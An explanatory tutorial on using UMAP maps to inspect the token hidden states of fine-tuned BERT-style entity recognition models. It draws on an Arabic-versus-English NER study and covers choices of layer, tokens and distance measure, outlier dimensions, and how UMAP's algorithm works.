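# Inspecting a fine-tuned transformer's token representations with UMAP plots

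## Tokens, hidden states and fine-tuning

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one list of numbers for each piece of the text. Each list may hold 768 numbers or several thousand, too many for a person to take in, so researchers use UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) to place the vectors as points on a flat plot. They colour the points by something they already know about the text, usually the correct label of each word or the kind of mistake the model made on it, and study how the colours group. With a fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further on a single task, they hope to see how the model separates the task's categories and where it confuses them. Readers need to know something about where the vectors come from to judge whether a plot supports such a conclusion.

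### From a sentence to vectors

BERT is a convenient model to start with because it is small and well documented. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models, follows a short news sentence through BERT's preprocessing in *Token classification*, a chapter of its online course. The sentence is "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb."

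A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens. Its fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries contains common words whole and rarer words only as fragments. The sentence has nine words, counting the full stop. The tokeniser keeps eight of them whole and splits "lamb" into "la" and "##mb", where the hash signs mark a continuation. It also adds a marker at the start and another at the end, which brings the total to 12 tokens.

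BERT then gives each token a starting vector, which is the sum of three learned vectors representing the token's vocabulary entry, its position in the sequence, and which of two input texts it belongs to. The starting vector for "German" contains no information about the neighbouring words.

The layers bring the context in. Within a layer, BERT multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To update "German", the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the sentence, divides each result by the square root of d (the number of entries in a key), and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The update is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the step is:

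softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. BERT-base runs 12 attention computations in parallel in every layer, then passes each token's result through a small feed-forward network. The output for each token is a new vector of 768 numbers, called the token's hidden state at that layer, which the next layer takes as input. For the 12 tokens of the example, the 12 layers produce 144 hidden states, or 110,592 numbers.

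A hidden state therefore belongs to one token in one context. "German" in another sentence has a different hidden state and appears as a separate point on a plot. BERT uses context from both directions, so the hidden state of "German" depends on "lamb" as well as "EU". In left-to-right models such as the GPT family, a token's hidden state depends only on the token itself and the tokens before it.

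### Entity tags

Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them by type. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) describes a competition on this task. The competition's English dataset, taken from Reuters news stories, became a standard benchmark. It has four types: persons (PER), organisations (ORG), locations (LOC) and miscellaneous names (MISC), which include nationalities.

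A name can span several words, so each tag also gives the word's place in the name. B marks the beginning of an entity, I marks a word further inside it, and O marks a word outside any entity.

| Word | Tag | Token or tokens |
|---|---|---|
| EU | B-ORG | EU |
| rejects | O | rejects |
| German | B-MISC | German |
| call | O | call |
| to | O | to |
| boycott | O | boycott |
| British | B-MISC | British |
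| lamb | O | la, ##mb |
| . | O | . |

This sentence has no I tag because each of its names is one word long. In another sentence in the dataset, "European Union" is tagged B-ORG on "European" and I-ORG on "Union". Four entity types with two tags each, plus O, make nine tags. This convention, IOB2, starts every entity with a B tag. An older one, IOB1, uses B only where an entity directly follows another of the same type, so "EU" would be tagged I-ORG.

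Researchers usually score the task by whole entities. If the annotators marked "London office" as a location and the model tags only "London", the prediction counts as wrong. Precision is the share of predicted entities that are correct, recall is the share of true entities that the model found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

BERT's training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words of text from books and English Wikipedia, without any entity tags. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of these with a mask token, and trained the model to predict the original token from the final hidden state at that position. They also trained it to predict whether one passage actually followed another in the source.

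Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues with labelled examples of one task. The researcher removes the output layer that predicted hidden tokens and adds a classification head, usually a single linear layer. For a hidden state h, the head computes one score per tag:

z = Wh + b

With nine tags, W is a matrix of 9 rows and 768 columns, and b is a list of nine numbers. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model predicts the tag with the highest probability. The head's weights begin as random numbers. Training adjusts both the head and the layers beneath it to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct tag. In a common setup, only a word's core token (its first piece) has a label during training.

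A linear head can separate two tags only if their hidden states lie on different sides of a flat boundary, so fine-tuning pushes the last layer's hidden states towards this arrangement. The tokens with one tag can form a single compact group or several scattered ones, and the head will work equally well as long as they are all on the correct side of the boundary.

BERT's hidden states contain much of the information needed for entity recognition before fine-tuning begins. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and obtained an F1 of 96.4 (out of 100) on the development portion of CoNLL-2003. They then kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only a separate two-layer recurrent network on the hidden states. This network reached 96.1 using the last four layers together and 94.9 using only the last layer. The network contributed to these scores, so they do not measure the hidden states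 alone, but they show that good entity recognition is possible without changing BERT's hidden states.

### What a point, a colour and a cluster stand for

The hidden states of BERT-base are vectors in a 768-dimensional space. No coordinate in it has an agreed meaning, and a model can rearrange the space from one layer to the next. *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the distances between token vectors, rather than their positions, as a sign of how tokens relate in meaning. A person can compare distances among thousands of points on a flat plot, but not in 768 dimensions. UMAP produces a 2D map that tries to keep each vector close to its nearest neighbours. Each point on the map represents one token in its context, and its colour shows a label chosen by the researcher, such as the token's entity tag. UMAP in its usual form does not use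 these labels to place the points. Researchers read a cluster as a set of tokens with similar vectors, and often infer that the model handles those tokens alike. That reading assumes that closeness on the map reflects closeness in the full 768-dimensional space, and that closeness in the full space matters for the model's output. A group that looks separate on the map is only an apparent cluster until someone has checked the first assumption.

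### The DeformAR study

The running example is a study by Ahmed Younes of the University of Sussex, who wanted to know why entity recognition works less well in Arabic than in English, even though the Arabic model had more pretraining text. *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025), a doctoral thesis, compares the two languages, and *DeformAR* (Younes, 2026), a shorter workshop paper, covers only Arabic. DeformAR is software that fine-tunes a model, collects its hidden states, predictions and losses, and displays them in linked plots, including UMAP maps of the tokens.

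The Arabic model is AraBERTv02-base, which has the same 12 layers and 768 dimensions as BERT-base. Younes fine-tuned it on ANERCorp, a corpus of Modern Standard Arabic news with the same four entity types as CoNLL-2003. The English model is the version of BERT-base that preserves capital letters. Capitals help identify names, and Arabic script has none. The figures in this table come from Younes's thesis, and the F1 scores use the stricter of two scoring modes.

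| | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 77 GB | 16 GB |
| Tokeniser vocabulary | about 64,000 | 30,000 |
| Fine-tuning corpus | ANERCorp | CoNLL-2003 |
| Training words | 125,102 | 203,621 |
| Training words in entities | 13,181 | 34,043 |
| Test words | 25,008 | 46,435 |
| Test words in entities | 3,375 | 8,112 |
| Overall F1 | 0.839 | 0.916 |

CAMeL Lab, which maintains the standard version of ANERCorp, used the sentences containing the first five sixths of the words as the training set and the rest as the test set. The test set is therefore the end of the corpus rather than a random sample.

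Younes used the same training settings for both languages. Each model made four passes over its training data in batches of 16, using the AdamW optimiser with a peak learning rate of 0.00005. The learning rate rose during the first tenth of training and then declined. All weights could change except bias terms and the weights of layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside each layer. The head was a single linear layer. Younes's thesis and the main text of the paper both describe leaving the later pieces of a split word out of the training loss, but an appendix to the paper contradicts this by describing a rule that gives those pieces I tags.

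English had far more labelled data, which alone might explain the higher score. To test this, Younes cut CoNLL-2003 down to 93,214 tokens, 11,676 of them in entities, and repeated the English experiment. F1 under the more lenient scoring mode was 0.911, compared with 0.913 on the full data. The amount of data alone therefore does not explain the gap, although Younes cautions that the test did not rule out other differences, such as the balance of entity types or the annotation conventions.

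The Arabic results vary a good deal by entity type. In the next table, the entity counts, precision and recall come from Younes's 2026 paper, and both F1 columns come from the thesis, again under strict scoring.

| Type | Arabic test entities | Arabic precision | Arabic recall | Arabic F1 | English F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOC | 668 | 0.893 | 0.934 | 0.913 | 0.927 |
| PER | 858 | 0.860 | 0.844 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
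| ORG | 450 | 0.784 | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.902 |
| MISC | 235 | 0.772 | 0.634 | 0.696 | 0.814 |

The Arabic model recognizes locations nearly as well as the English one does. It is weakest on miscellaneous names, with a recall of 0.634. It failed to match 86 of the 235 miscellaneous names in the test set, compared with 44 of the 668 locations.

The thesis also reports slightly different Arabic figures, with a precision of 0.892 and a recall of 0.927 for locations, and 0.737 and 0.621 for miscellaneous names. These come from the lenient mode, which accepts an entity even if the model started it with an I tag instead of the B tag that IOB2 requires. The strict mode discards such entities. For all four entity types, the precision and recall in the 2026 paper give exactly the strict F1 scores in the thesis, so both texts appear to describe the same predictions.

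The annotations contain errors. Younes cites a revision of ANERCorp that changed 6.4% of its annotations, and an estimate that up to 7.5% of the labels in CoNLL-2003 are wrong. Some points on a map coloured by tag will therefore have the wrong colour, whatever the model has learned.

### History of the practice

In 2019, van Aken and colleagues published layer-by-layer plots of token vectors from BERT models fine-tuned to answer questions. They used principal component analysis, a linear method of reducing dimensions that is older than UMAP. Interactive tools followed, including *T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), which let users colour a scatter plot of hidden states by label, prediction or loss and compare two training checkpoints side by side. Some of the 20 researchers who saw the tool demonstrated worried about how much information the reduction to two dimensions discards.

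## Choosing which token vectors to plot

A researcher discards most of the available hidden states before running UMAP. BERT-base produces 12 for every token, so the 25,008 words of the ANERCorp test set have about 300,000, even counting only one token per word. A plot usually shows a few thousand points from a single layer. The researcher also has to choose how to measure distance between the 768-dimensional vectors. Any of these choices can create an apparent cluster or hide a real one.

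### Which layer

For a fine-tuned classifier, the usual choice is the last layer, because the classification head uses only that layer's hidden states. Younes plots layer 12 for both languages. If two tags overlap at that layer in the full-dimensional space, the head will have trouble separating them. Overlap at layer 6 is much weaker evidence of a problem, since six more layers can still separate the tags.

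Middle layers are instead useful for seeing how the model arrives at its output. In their study of question answering, van Aken and colleagues plotted the tokens of a single question and its source text at each layer. In one example, the question asks for a common punishment in the UK and Ireland, and the answer is "detention". In an early layer of the fine-tuned BERT, words about schools form one group and names of countries another. In the middle layers, "detention" is near "schools" and the countries that use the punishment. In later layers, the question's tokens move next to the sentence that contains the answer, and in the last layer "detention" is separate from the other tokens. The researchers saw the same four phases in all three datasets they used.

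The plots alone would be weak evidence for that account. The researchers tried three reduction methods and published the one with the most distinct clusters, principal component analysis (PCA). They also ran k-means, a clustering algorithm, on the full vectors, but they chose the number of clusters to match what they had seen in the plots. Their probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from hidden states, provide better evidence. Probe accuracy peaked in earlier layers for entity types than for coreference (which words refer to the same thing) and relations between entities. The probes identified the relevant sentences best in the last layers. In a larger BERT fine-tuned on one of the datasets, the last layers had lost information about entities and coreference that was still present in the pretrained model's last layers, so a plot of the last layer can miss information the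 model computed in earlier layers.

Later studies broadly agree that depth matters, but they do not single out one best layer. *LMFingerprints* (Sevastjanova, Kalouli and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier probing work on BERT, which places surface features of words in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and word senses higher up, and notes that the findings on meaning conflict. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares all the layers of three models on MTEB, a collection of text-embedding tasks. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often about halfway up. That result concerns general-purpose embeddings, so it gives no reason to prefer layer 6 for examining what a fine-tuned head can separate. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) points out that layer studies are hard to compare because they measure different things,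 from probe accuracy to the similarity between whole layers.

A researcher without a specific hypothesis can plot the last layer and one near the middle, but should choose both layers before seeing any plots. Plotting all 12 layers and publishing the clearest plot also selects for accidental patterns.

### Which tokens

Younes's thesis separates core tokens from ignored tokens. The ignored tokens are the later pieces of split words, the markers at the start and end of the sequence, and the padding that brings short sequences up to a common length. Padded to 256 tokens, the sentence about British lamb has 9 core tokens, 244 padding tokens and 3 other ignored tokens. The model can return a vector for each of them, so a script that doesn't remove padding will plot mostly padding vectors.

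If the map contains only core tokens, each point represents one word with one tag and was included in the training loss. The later pieces of words are worth adding for questions about tokenisation, such as whether the model handles heavily split names differently. They need their own colour because they usually have no label in training. Copying the word's tag onto every piece counts long words several times, and Younes rejected that scheme for training because it can distort the distribution of tags.

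The start and end markers are poor candidates for a map of entity tags because they have no tag and tend to form islands. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how similar token vectors are in direction, on a scale where 1 means identical. In layers 2 to 11 of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, tokens at the first position, which normally holds the start marker, had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.564 elsewhere. A few coordinates also take unusual values at full stops, which can isolate full stops in the same way. But a full stop is a core token with a valid O tag, so there is less reason to drop it. Keeping punctuation in the calculation and giving it its own symbol on the plot avoids having to decide whether to drop it.

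Many plots show only a sample of tokens, in which a rare tag can almost vanish. About 13.5% of the words in the ANERCorp test set belong to entities, so a random sample of 1,000 words would contain around 135 entity words. Only about nine would begin a miscellaneous name, the type on which the Arabic model does worst. UMAP links each point to a number of neighbours set by n_neighbors, often 15. Each of the nine tokens would therefore have some neighbours with other tags, even if the model grouped the nine perfectly.

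Sampling 100 tokens from each of the nine tags would fix the shortage but distort the map. O would make up a ninth of the points, compared with 86.5% of the actual words. Entity tokens that lie among ordinary words in the full space would lose most of those neighbours, so the tags would look better separated than they are. It is safer to run UMAP on all the tokens, or on a large random sample, and balance the tags only when choosing which points to plot. The ANERCorp test set is small enough to need no sampling. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) fitted UMAP on 100,000 vectors and then placed 500,000 others on the finished map.

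Users often leave these choices to software defaults without noticing. ExplaiNER, a tool for inspecting entity recognition models, plots 1,000 tokens by default, with n_neighbors of 15, min_dist of 0.1 (which controls how tightly UMAP may pack the points) and Euclidean distance. Its source code, hosted by TU Wien, computes the map from every token in the dataset but draws only the first 1,000 rows. These come from the opening sentences of the file, so they are neither random nor balanced, and in a news corpus they may cover only a handful of articles.

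Frequent words can also dominate a cluster. Sevastjanova and colleagues had found in earlier work that the most similar vectors usually belong to the same word in different contexts, so they excluded these repeats from their neighbour lists. A cluster of 40 tokens tagged B-LOC might be 40 occurrences of "Egypt". Plotting only a few occurrences of each word shows whether the cluster includes other names.

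### Which distance

UMAP starts by finding each vector's nearest neighbours, so it needs a measure of distance. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two vectors x and y:

d(x, y) = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

If all vectors have length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, and the two measures give the same neighbours.

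ExplaiNER's menu does not include cosine distance, which Younes uses. Ning and colleagues chose cosine distance because of a common hypothesis that language models represent features as directions. For a classification head, a vector's length also matters somewhat. Doubling a hidden state h doubles Wh, which widens the gaps between the tag scores (setting aside the constant b) and makes the model more confident in the same prediction. Euclidean distance preserves this difference in confidence, which is lost with cosine distance.

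Cosine similarity also depends on where the origin lies. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. After subtracting their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions and their similarity is −1. Their Euclidean distance is 2 in both cases. Hidden states often crowd into a narrow cone, like the original two vectors, which researchers call anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it by averaging the cosine similarity of randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. In BERT, anisotropy was stronger in the second-to-last layer than in the last.

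Timkey and van Schijndel then measured how much each coordinate contributed to the average similarity between random tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of it. In layer 11 of BERT, a single coordinate contributed 88%. After they removed the five largest contributors, the average stayed at or below 0.25 in every layer of the four transformers they tested. The cone therefore came mostly from a few outlier dimensions, which are coordinates whose values lie far from zero or vary much more than the rest.

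Such a coordinate can also dominate Euclidean distance. Suppose two BERT vectors differ by 0.1 in 767 coordinates and by 5 in the remaining one. The 767 coordinates add 767 × 0.1² = 7.67 to the squared distance, and the last one adds 5² = 25. That one coordinate accounts for 25 / 32.67, or about 77%, of the total, so which tokens UMAP treats as neighbours would depend largely on it.

How far this happens depends on the model and the measure. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the most dominant coordinate from BERT's last layer, the remaining 767 explained 99% of the variance in the original Euclidean distances but only 21% of the variance in the original cosine similarities. When they removed three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer, the rest explained 33% for Euclidean distance and 23% for cosine similarity. On these numbers, Euclidean distance is the safer choice for BERT's last layer,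 and neither measure is safe for GPT-2's. The tests used pretrained models, and fine-tuning may change the results, so they do not show that Younes's cosine maps are wrong. But they are a good reason to redraw such maps with a second distance.

The coordinates that dominate distance may also matter little to the model's output. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet, the predicted words hardly changed. The mismatch between the coordinates' effect on distance and their effect on output was smaller in BERT.

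The simplest correction is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the odd coordinate in the example has a standard deviation of 5 and the others 0.1, every difference becomes 1, and the odd coordinate's share falls from 77% to 0.13%. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections against human ratings of word similarity. Standardising helped in all but the early layers of BERT. Centring, which only subtracts the mean, did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions vary too much. With standardised vectors, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so some of the middle layers' apparent advantage had come from the distance measure.

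The size of the effect is hard to predict. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compares the same set of cosine similarities before and after standardising. For LLaMA2, the rankings before and after correlated at 0.960 on natural English sentences but only 0.650 on neutral ones.

Standardising can also overcorrect, because it gives every coordinate the same weight, including those that contain mostly noise. In a fine-tuned model, a coordinate may vary widely because it separates the tags, and standardising removes that extra weight. Researchers have also recently become less inclined to treat anisotropy as a defect. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports it in image and audio models too, so the properties of language cannot fully explain it. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that perfectly even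 spaces can be incompatible with the clusters and linear classification that a fine-tuned classifier needs. The degree of anisotropy also differs between models. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) describes the Pythia models as less anisotropic than other transformers, though still more so than state-space models, a rival architecture. A researcher should therefore measure the average similarity of random pairs in the model being studied, draw the map with and without standardising, and look for an explanation for any cluster that appears in only one version.

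Some researchers run PCA before UMAP to save memory and time. Ning and colleagues cut LLaMA vectors from 4,096 dimensions to 512 and describe the effect of such a reduction as minimal. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, so it does not remove outlier dimensions, and standardising can help only if it is done before PCA. PCA can also drop a low-variance direction that separates a rare tag. With 768 dimensions and a few thousand tokens, it saves little memory or time.

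### Extra precautions for generative models

Left-to-right language models often have a few values so large that they overwhelm the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists a value of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude is 0.2. These values occur in a couple of fixed coordinates and at very few tokens. In LLaMA2-13B they appear only at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B they also appear at the first full stop or line break, and in Mixtral-8x7B they also appear at words such as "and" and "of".

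Standardising does not solve this problem. If one token in a thousand has the value 2,622 in some coordinate and the others are near zero, the standard deviation is about 83, and the extreme token still lies more than 30 standard deviations out. Cosine distance removes the effect of length, but the affected tokens can still form a separate cluster. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that the large values make the hidden states of these tokens nearly constant, so their vectors point in nearly the same direction even when the tokens come from unrelated texts. In the Llama and Qwen models studied, the large values arise in the early layers, persist through the middle and disappear near the end, so a map of a middle layer is most likely to be affected.

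The usual remedy is to leave out the first token. Van Aken's team did this for GPT-2, where the first token formed its own cluster in most layers, and Ning and colleagues often do the same. This is not always enough, because later tokens can also have massive activations. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) gives an example with massive activations at positions 0, 20 and 21. Comparing each token's largest value with the layer's median will find the affected tokens at any position.

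Other outliers can survive these steps. Ning and colleagues used cosine distance and left out the first token, yet some of their LLaMA maps had a few distant points that squeezed everything else into a small area. The vectors were the outputs of single attention and feed-forward steps, not complete hidden states. In the 15 texts they examined by hand, the outliers were one full stop in one text and 137 formatting characters, nearly all vertical bars, in another. The full stop and a vertical bar nearly overlapped on the map, although their cosine similarity was only about 0.08. Outliers became more common when they fitted UMAP on 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000, and a day of adjusting settings did not eliminate them.

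A token's position in the text can also affect where it appears on the map. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, and Ning and colleagues found that these vectors trace a helix through its hidden states. In LLaMA, early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud. In one BERT example from van Aken and colleagues, tokens in layer 7 grouped by the sentence they came from. Colouring a trial map by position will reveal such patterns, which could otherwise be mistaken for categories of meaning.

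For generated text, the researcher must also decide what each point represents. *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) plots one point per document and shows the hidden states of each output step when the user clicks on a point. A plot that includes both prompt tokens and generated tokens should distinguish them.

### What a paper should report

A caption such as "UMAP of the last layer" does not specify most of these choices. Even the layer is ambiguous, since the last layer of BERT-base is number 11 in van Aken's figures and number 12 in Timkey and van Schijndel's tables. ExplaiNER's code fixes a random seed for its other two reduction methods but not for UMAP, so the same data and settings can produce a different map. Another researcher would need the following to redraw a plot.

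| Choice | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact checkpoint, fine-tuning data and training seed |
| Input | Dataset split, maximum length, and whether each input is a sentence or a longer passage |
| Layer | Number, whether counting starts at 0 or 1, and whether the vectors come before or after any final normalisation |
| Tokens | Treatment of later word pieces, markers, padding, punctuation and tokens with extreme values |
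| Sample | Number of vectors used to fit UMAP, number drawn, method of selection and count for each tag |
| Preparation | Centring, standardising, scaling to length 1 and PCA, in the order applied |
| Distance | Euclidean, cosine or other |
| UMAP | n_neighbors, min_dist, random seed and software version |

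## How UMAP turns vectors into a 2D map

UMAP takes a table with one row per token and, for BERT-base, 768 columns. It first builds a neighbour graph, which links each token to the tokens nearest to it in the full space. It then arranges points on a plane so that linked tokens end up close together. In *UMAP*, McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive the method from topology, but they also describe it as a series of computations on a graph, which is enough to understand what happens to the hidden states.

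### Weighting the neighbours

The n_neighbors parameter, written k in the formulas, sets how many neighbours UMAP looks for around each token. Comparing every pair among the 25,008 words of the ANERCorp test set would take about 313 million distance calculations. UMAP instead uses an approximate search, Nearest-Neighbor-Descent, which starts with a rough list of neighbours and improves it by checking the neighbours of those neighbours. This search can miss a few true neighbours, but its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of tokens.

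UMAP then gives each link a weight between 0 and 1. The weight of the link from token i to its neighbour j is:

w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between the two hidden states, and ρᵢ (rho) is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. Subtracting ρᵢ gives the nearest neighbour a weight of exactly 1. The maximum in the formula matters only for exact duplicates of i, which UMAP skips when it sets ρᵢ. These duplicates also get a weight of 1. The scale σᵢ (sigma) controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. UMAP searches for the value of σᵢ at which the token's k weights add up to log₂(k), a target that McInnes and his co-authors picked by experiment.

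Suppose a token has four neighbours, at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. Then ρ is 1.0, and the weights must add up to log₂(4) = 2. The nearest neighbour contributes 1, so the other three must supply the rest:

exp(−0.2/σ) + exp(−0.5/σ) + exp(−1.0/σ) = 1

A σ of 0.3 gives a sum of 0.74, which is too low, and 0.5 gives 1.17, which is too high. The solution is about 0.41.

| Distance | Distance beyond ρ | Weight |
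|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.615 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.297 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.088 |

If every distance were ten times larger, the nearest neighbour would be at 10, so ρ would be 10 and σ would be about 4.1 instead of 0.41. The amount by which each distance exceeds ρ would also grow tenfold, so all four weights would stay the same. A token in a crowded part of the full space can therefore have the same weights as a token in a sparse part, and the graph does not record how dense either region is.

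UMAP deliberately gives each token, in effect, its own unit of distance. umap-learn's *How UMAP Works*, a guide to the Python package by the method's inventors, explains why. The theory behind UMAP works best if the data are spread evenly over a curved surface within the full space. Real data are uneven, so UMAP treats them as evenly spread by making the unit of distance longer where points are sparse and shorter where they are dense.

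Subtracting ρ keeps the weights distinct in high-dimensional spaces, where a point's tenth neighbour is often only slightly further away than its first. For example, if a point has four neighbours at distances 20.0, 20.2, 20.5 and 21.0, the furthest is only 5% further away than the nearest. Without ρ, all four weights would be close to 0.5. With ρ, they are the same as in the table.

The drawback is that even a remote token gets a full-strength link to its nearest neighbour. The effect can be worst with a distance that has an upper limit, such as cosine distance. umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide* warns that points maximally different from the rest of the data will be linked at full strength to a random set of others, and that too many such points can join regions that have no real connection. The disconnection_distance setting cuts links at or beyond a chosen length, and is worth trying when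 a few tokens have the extreme values described in the previous section.

Running the worked example in umap-learn will give different numbers, because the software counts a token as its own first neighbour. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) point out in *On UMAP's true loss function* that each token therefore has one link fewer than n_neighbors suggests. With the default of 15, a token has 14 links, whose weights add up to log₂(15), or about 3.9. To have four real neighbours, a token needs n_neighbors = 5, and the weights then add up to log₂(5), or about 2.32. This changes the example's weights to 1, 0.71, 0.43 and 0.18.

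### Merging the two directions

The weights so far run in one direction. Call the token in the example A and its second neighbour B. The link from A to B has a weight of 0.615. If B lies in a more crowded region, A may be one of B's most distant neighbours, and the link from B to A may have a weight of only 0.10. UMAP merges two weights a and b into one:

a + b − ab = 0.615 + 0.10 − 0.0615 ≈ 0.65

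If the two weights are read as independent probabilities that each link exists, the merged weight is the probability that at least one of them exists. If A is not in B's list, b is 0 and the merged link keeps the weight 0.615. A token can therefore be linked to many tokens that are not among its own nearest neighbours.

Under this rule, one strong link in either direction is enough to make the combined link strong. The `set_op_mix_ratio` setting, which few users change, can move the rule towards the stricter product ab. The product would be about 0.06 here and would remove every link that runs in only one direction. Under the default rule, every token keeps at least one link of weight 1.

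From this point on, UMAP makes almost no use of the hidden states. *The Theory behind UMAP?* (2026) notes that the next step treats the points of the graph purely as labels and generates new coordinates for them. The main exception is when the graph falls into separate pieces, because umap-learn then uses the original distances to decide where to put the pieces at the start.

### The starting layout

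UMAP does not normally begin with random positions. By default it uses spectral embedding, an older technique that turns a graph into coordinates. The idea is to make the following sum as small as possible, where wᵢⱼ is the merged weight and yᵢ is the position of token i on the map:

Σ wᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²

Placing all tokens at the same spot would reduce the sum to zero, so the method adds a constraint that forces them to spread out. The solution comes from a matrix called the normalised Laplacian:

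L = D^(−1/2) (D − W) D^(−1/2)

W holds the merged weights, and D is a diagonal matrix with the total weight of each token's links. UMAP computes the eigenvectors of L with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues. Each eigenvector contains one number per token, so two of them give every token a horizontal and a vertical position. If the graph consists of two large groups with few links between them, one of these eigenvectors usually places the groups at opposite ends.

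McInnes and his co-authors chose this start because it makes the later steps faster and more stable. The choice of start also strongly influences the finished map. *SQuadMDS* (Lambert, de Bodt and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which the overall arrangement of UMAP and t-SNE maps reflected the starting layout more than the optimisation. Two runs from different random starts would probably put the same groups in different places.

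Yang (2026), in *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph*, goes further and argues that every step after the starting layout refines the spectral solution. The proof is narrower than the title suggests. It covers only the forces that pull tokens together, and the match with spectral clustering is exact only if a Gaussian curve replaces the one UMAP uses to measure closeness on the map. With UMAP's own curve, the match is approximate and holds when linked points are already close. The argument still plausibly explains why the starting layout matters so much, because the later steps adjust positions link by link and can do little to reorganise whole groups.

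### Attraction and repulsion

To improve the layout, UMAP needs a measure of closeness on the map that it can compare with the weights in the graph. For two points at a distance r on the map, it uses:

v = 1 / (1 + a r^(2b))

The closeness of two points on the map is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. UMAP adjusts a and b to fit the smooth formula as closely as possible to a target curve, which equals 1 up to a distance of min_dist and then decays as exp(−(r − min_dist)). With the umap-learn default min_dist of 0.1, a is about 1.58 and b about 0.90. Points 0.1 apart have a closeness of 0.98, points 1 apart have 0.39, and points 3 apart have 0.08. UMAP uses the same distance scale for every token on the map, instead of a separate scale for each token as in the full space.

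A perfect map would give every pair a closeness v equal to its weight w in the graph, with w = 0 for pairs that have no link. McInnes and his co-authors measure the mismatch with cross-entropy, summed over all pairs:

Σ [ w log(w / v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w) / (1 − v)) ]

The weights do not change during the layout, so minimising this sum is the same as minimising a shorter one:

−Σ [ w log v + (1 − w) log(1 − v) ]

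The term w log v pulls linked points together, because the loss falls as they get closer. A larger weight makes this pull stronger. The term (1 − w) log(1 − v) pushes points with a weak link or no link apart, because the loss falls as the distance between them grows. For a single pair with a weight of 0.65, the loss is lowest when v is also 0.65, which happens at a distance of about 0.55 on the map. A pair with a weight of 0.09 would settle about 2.9 apart. In a real map, each token has many links that pull it in different directions.

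Computing the repulsion exactly would mean visiting all 313 million pairs of the ANERCorp test set again and again. UMAP samples instead. In each pass over the graph it does the following:

1. It selects each link with a probability equal to its weight. A link of 0.65 comes up in about 130 of 200 passes, and a link of 0.09 in about 18.
2. It moves the two tokens of the selected link slightly towards each other.
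3. It draws five tokens at random from the whole data set and pushes one of the two linked tokens away from each of them.

This shortcut is called negative sampling. UMAP treats the five random tokens as unrelated to the token it is moving, but does not check whether they are. In a set of 25,008 tokens this is nearly always correct, because each token is linked to only a handful of others. In a set of 100 tokens, a random draw would pick one of a token's 14 neighbours about 14% of the time. McInnes and his co-authors advise particular care with fewer than 500 points, where both the sampling and the approximate neighbour search can produce poor maps.

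The steps shrink with each pass until the layout stops changing. By default, umap-learn makes 200 passes for large data sets and 500 for small ones.

The strength of the push depends heavily on distance. Taking the derivative of log(1 − v) gives a push proportional to:

2b / (r (1 + a r^(2b)))

At the default settings, two points 10 units apart on the map repel each other less than 1/300 as strongly as two points 1 unit apart. Once two groups with no links between them have moved far apart, almost no force changes the distance between them, so that distance is weak evidence of how far apart they are in the full space.

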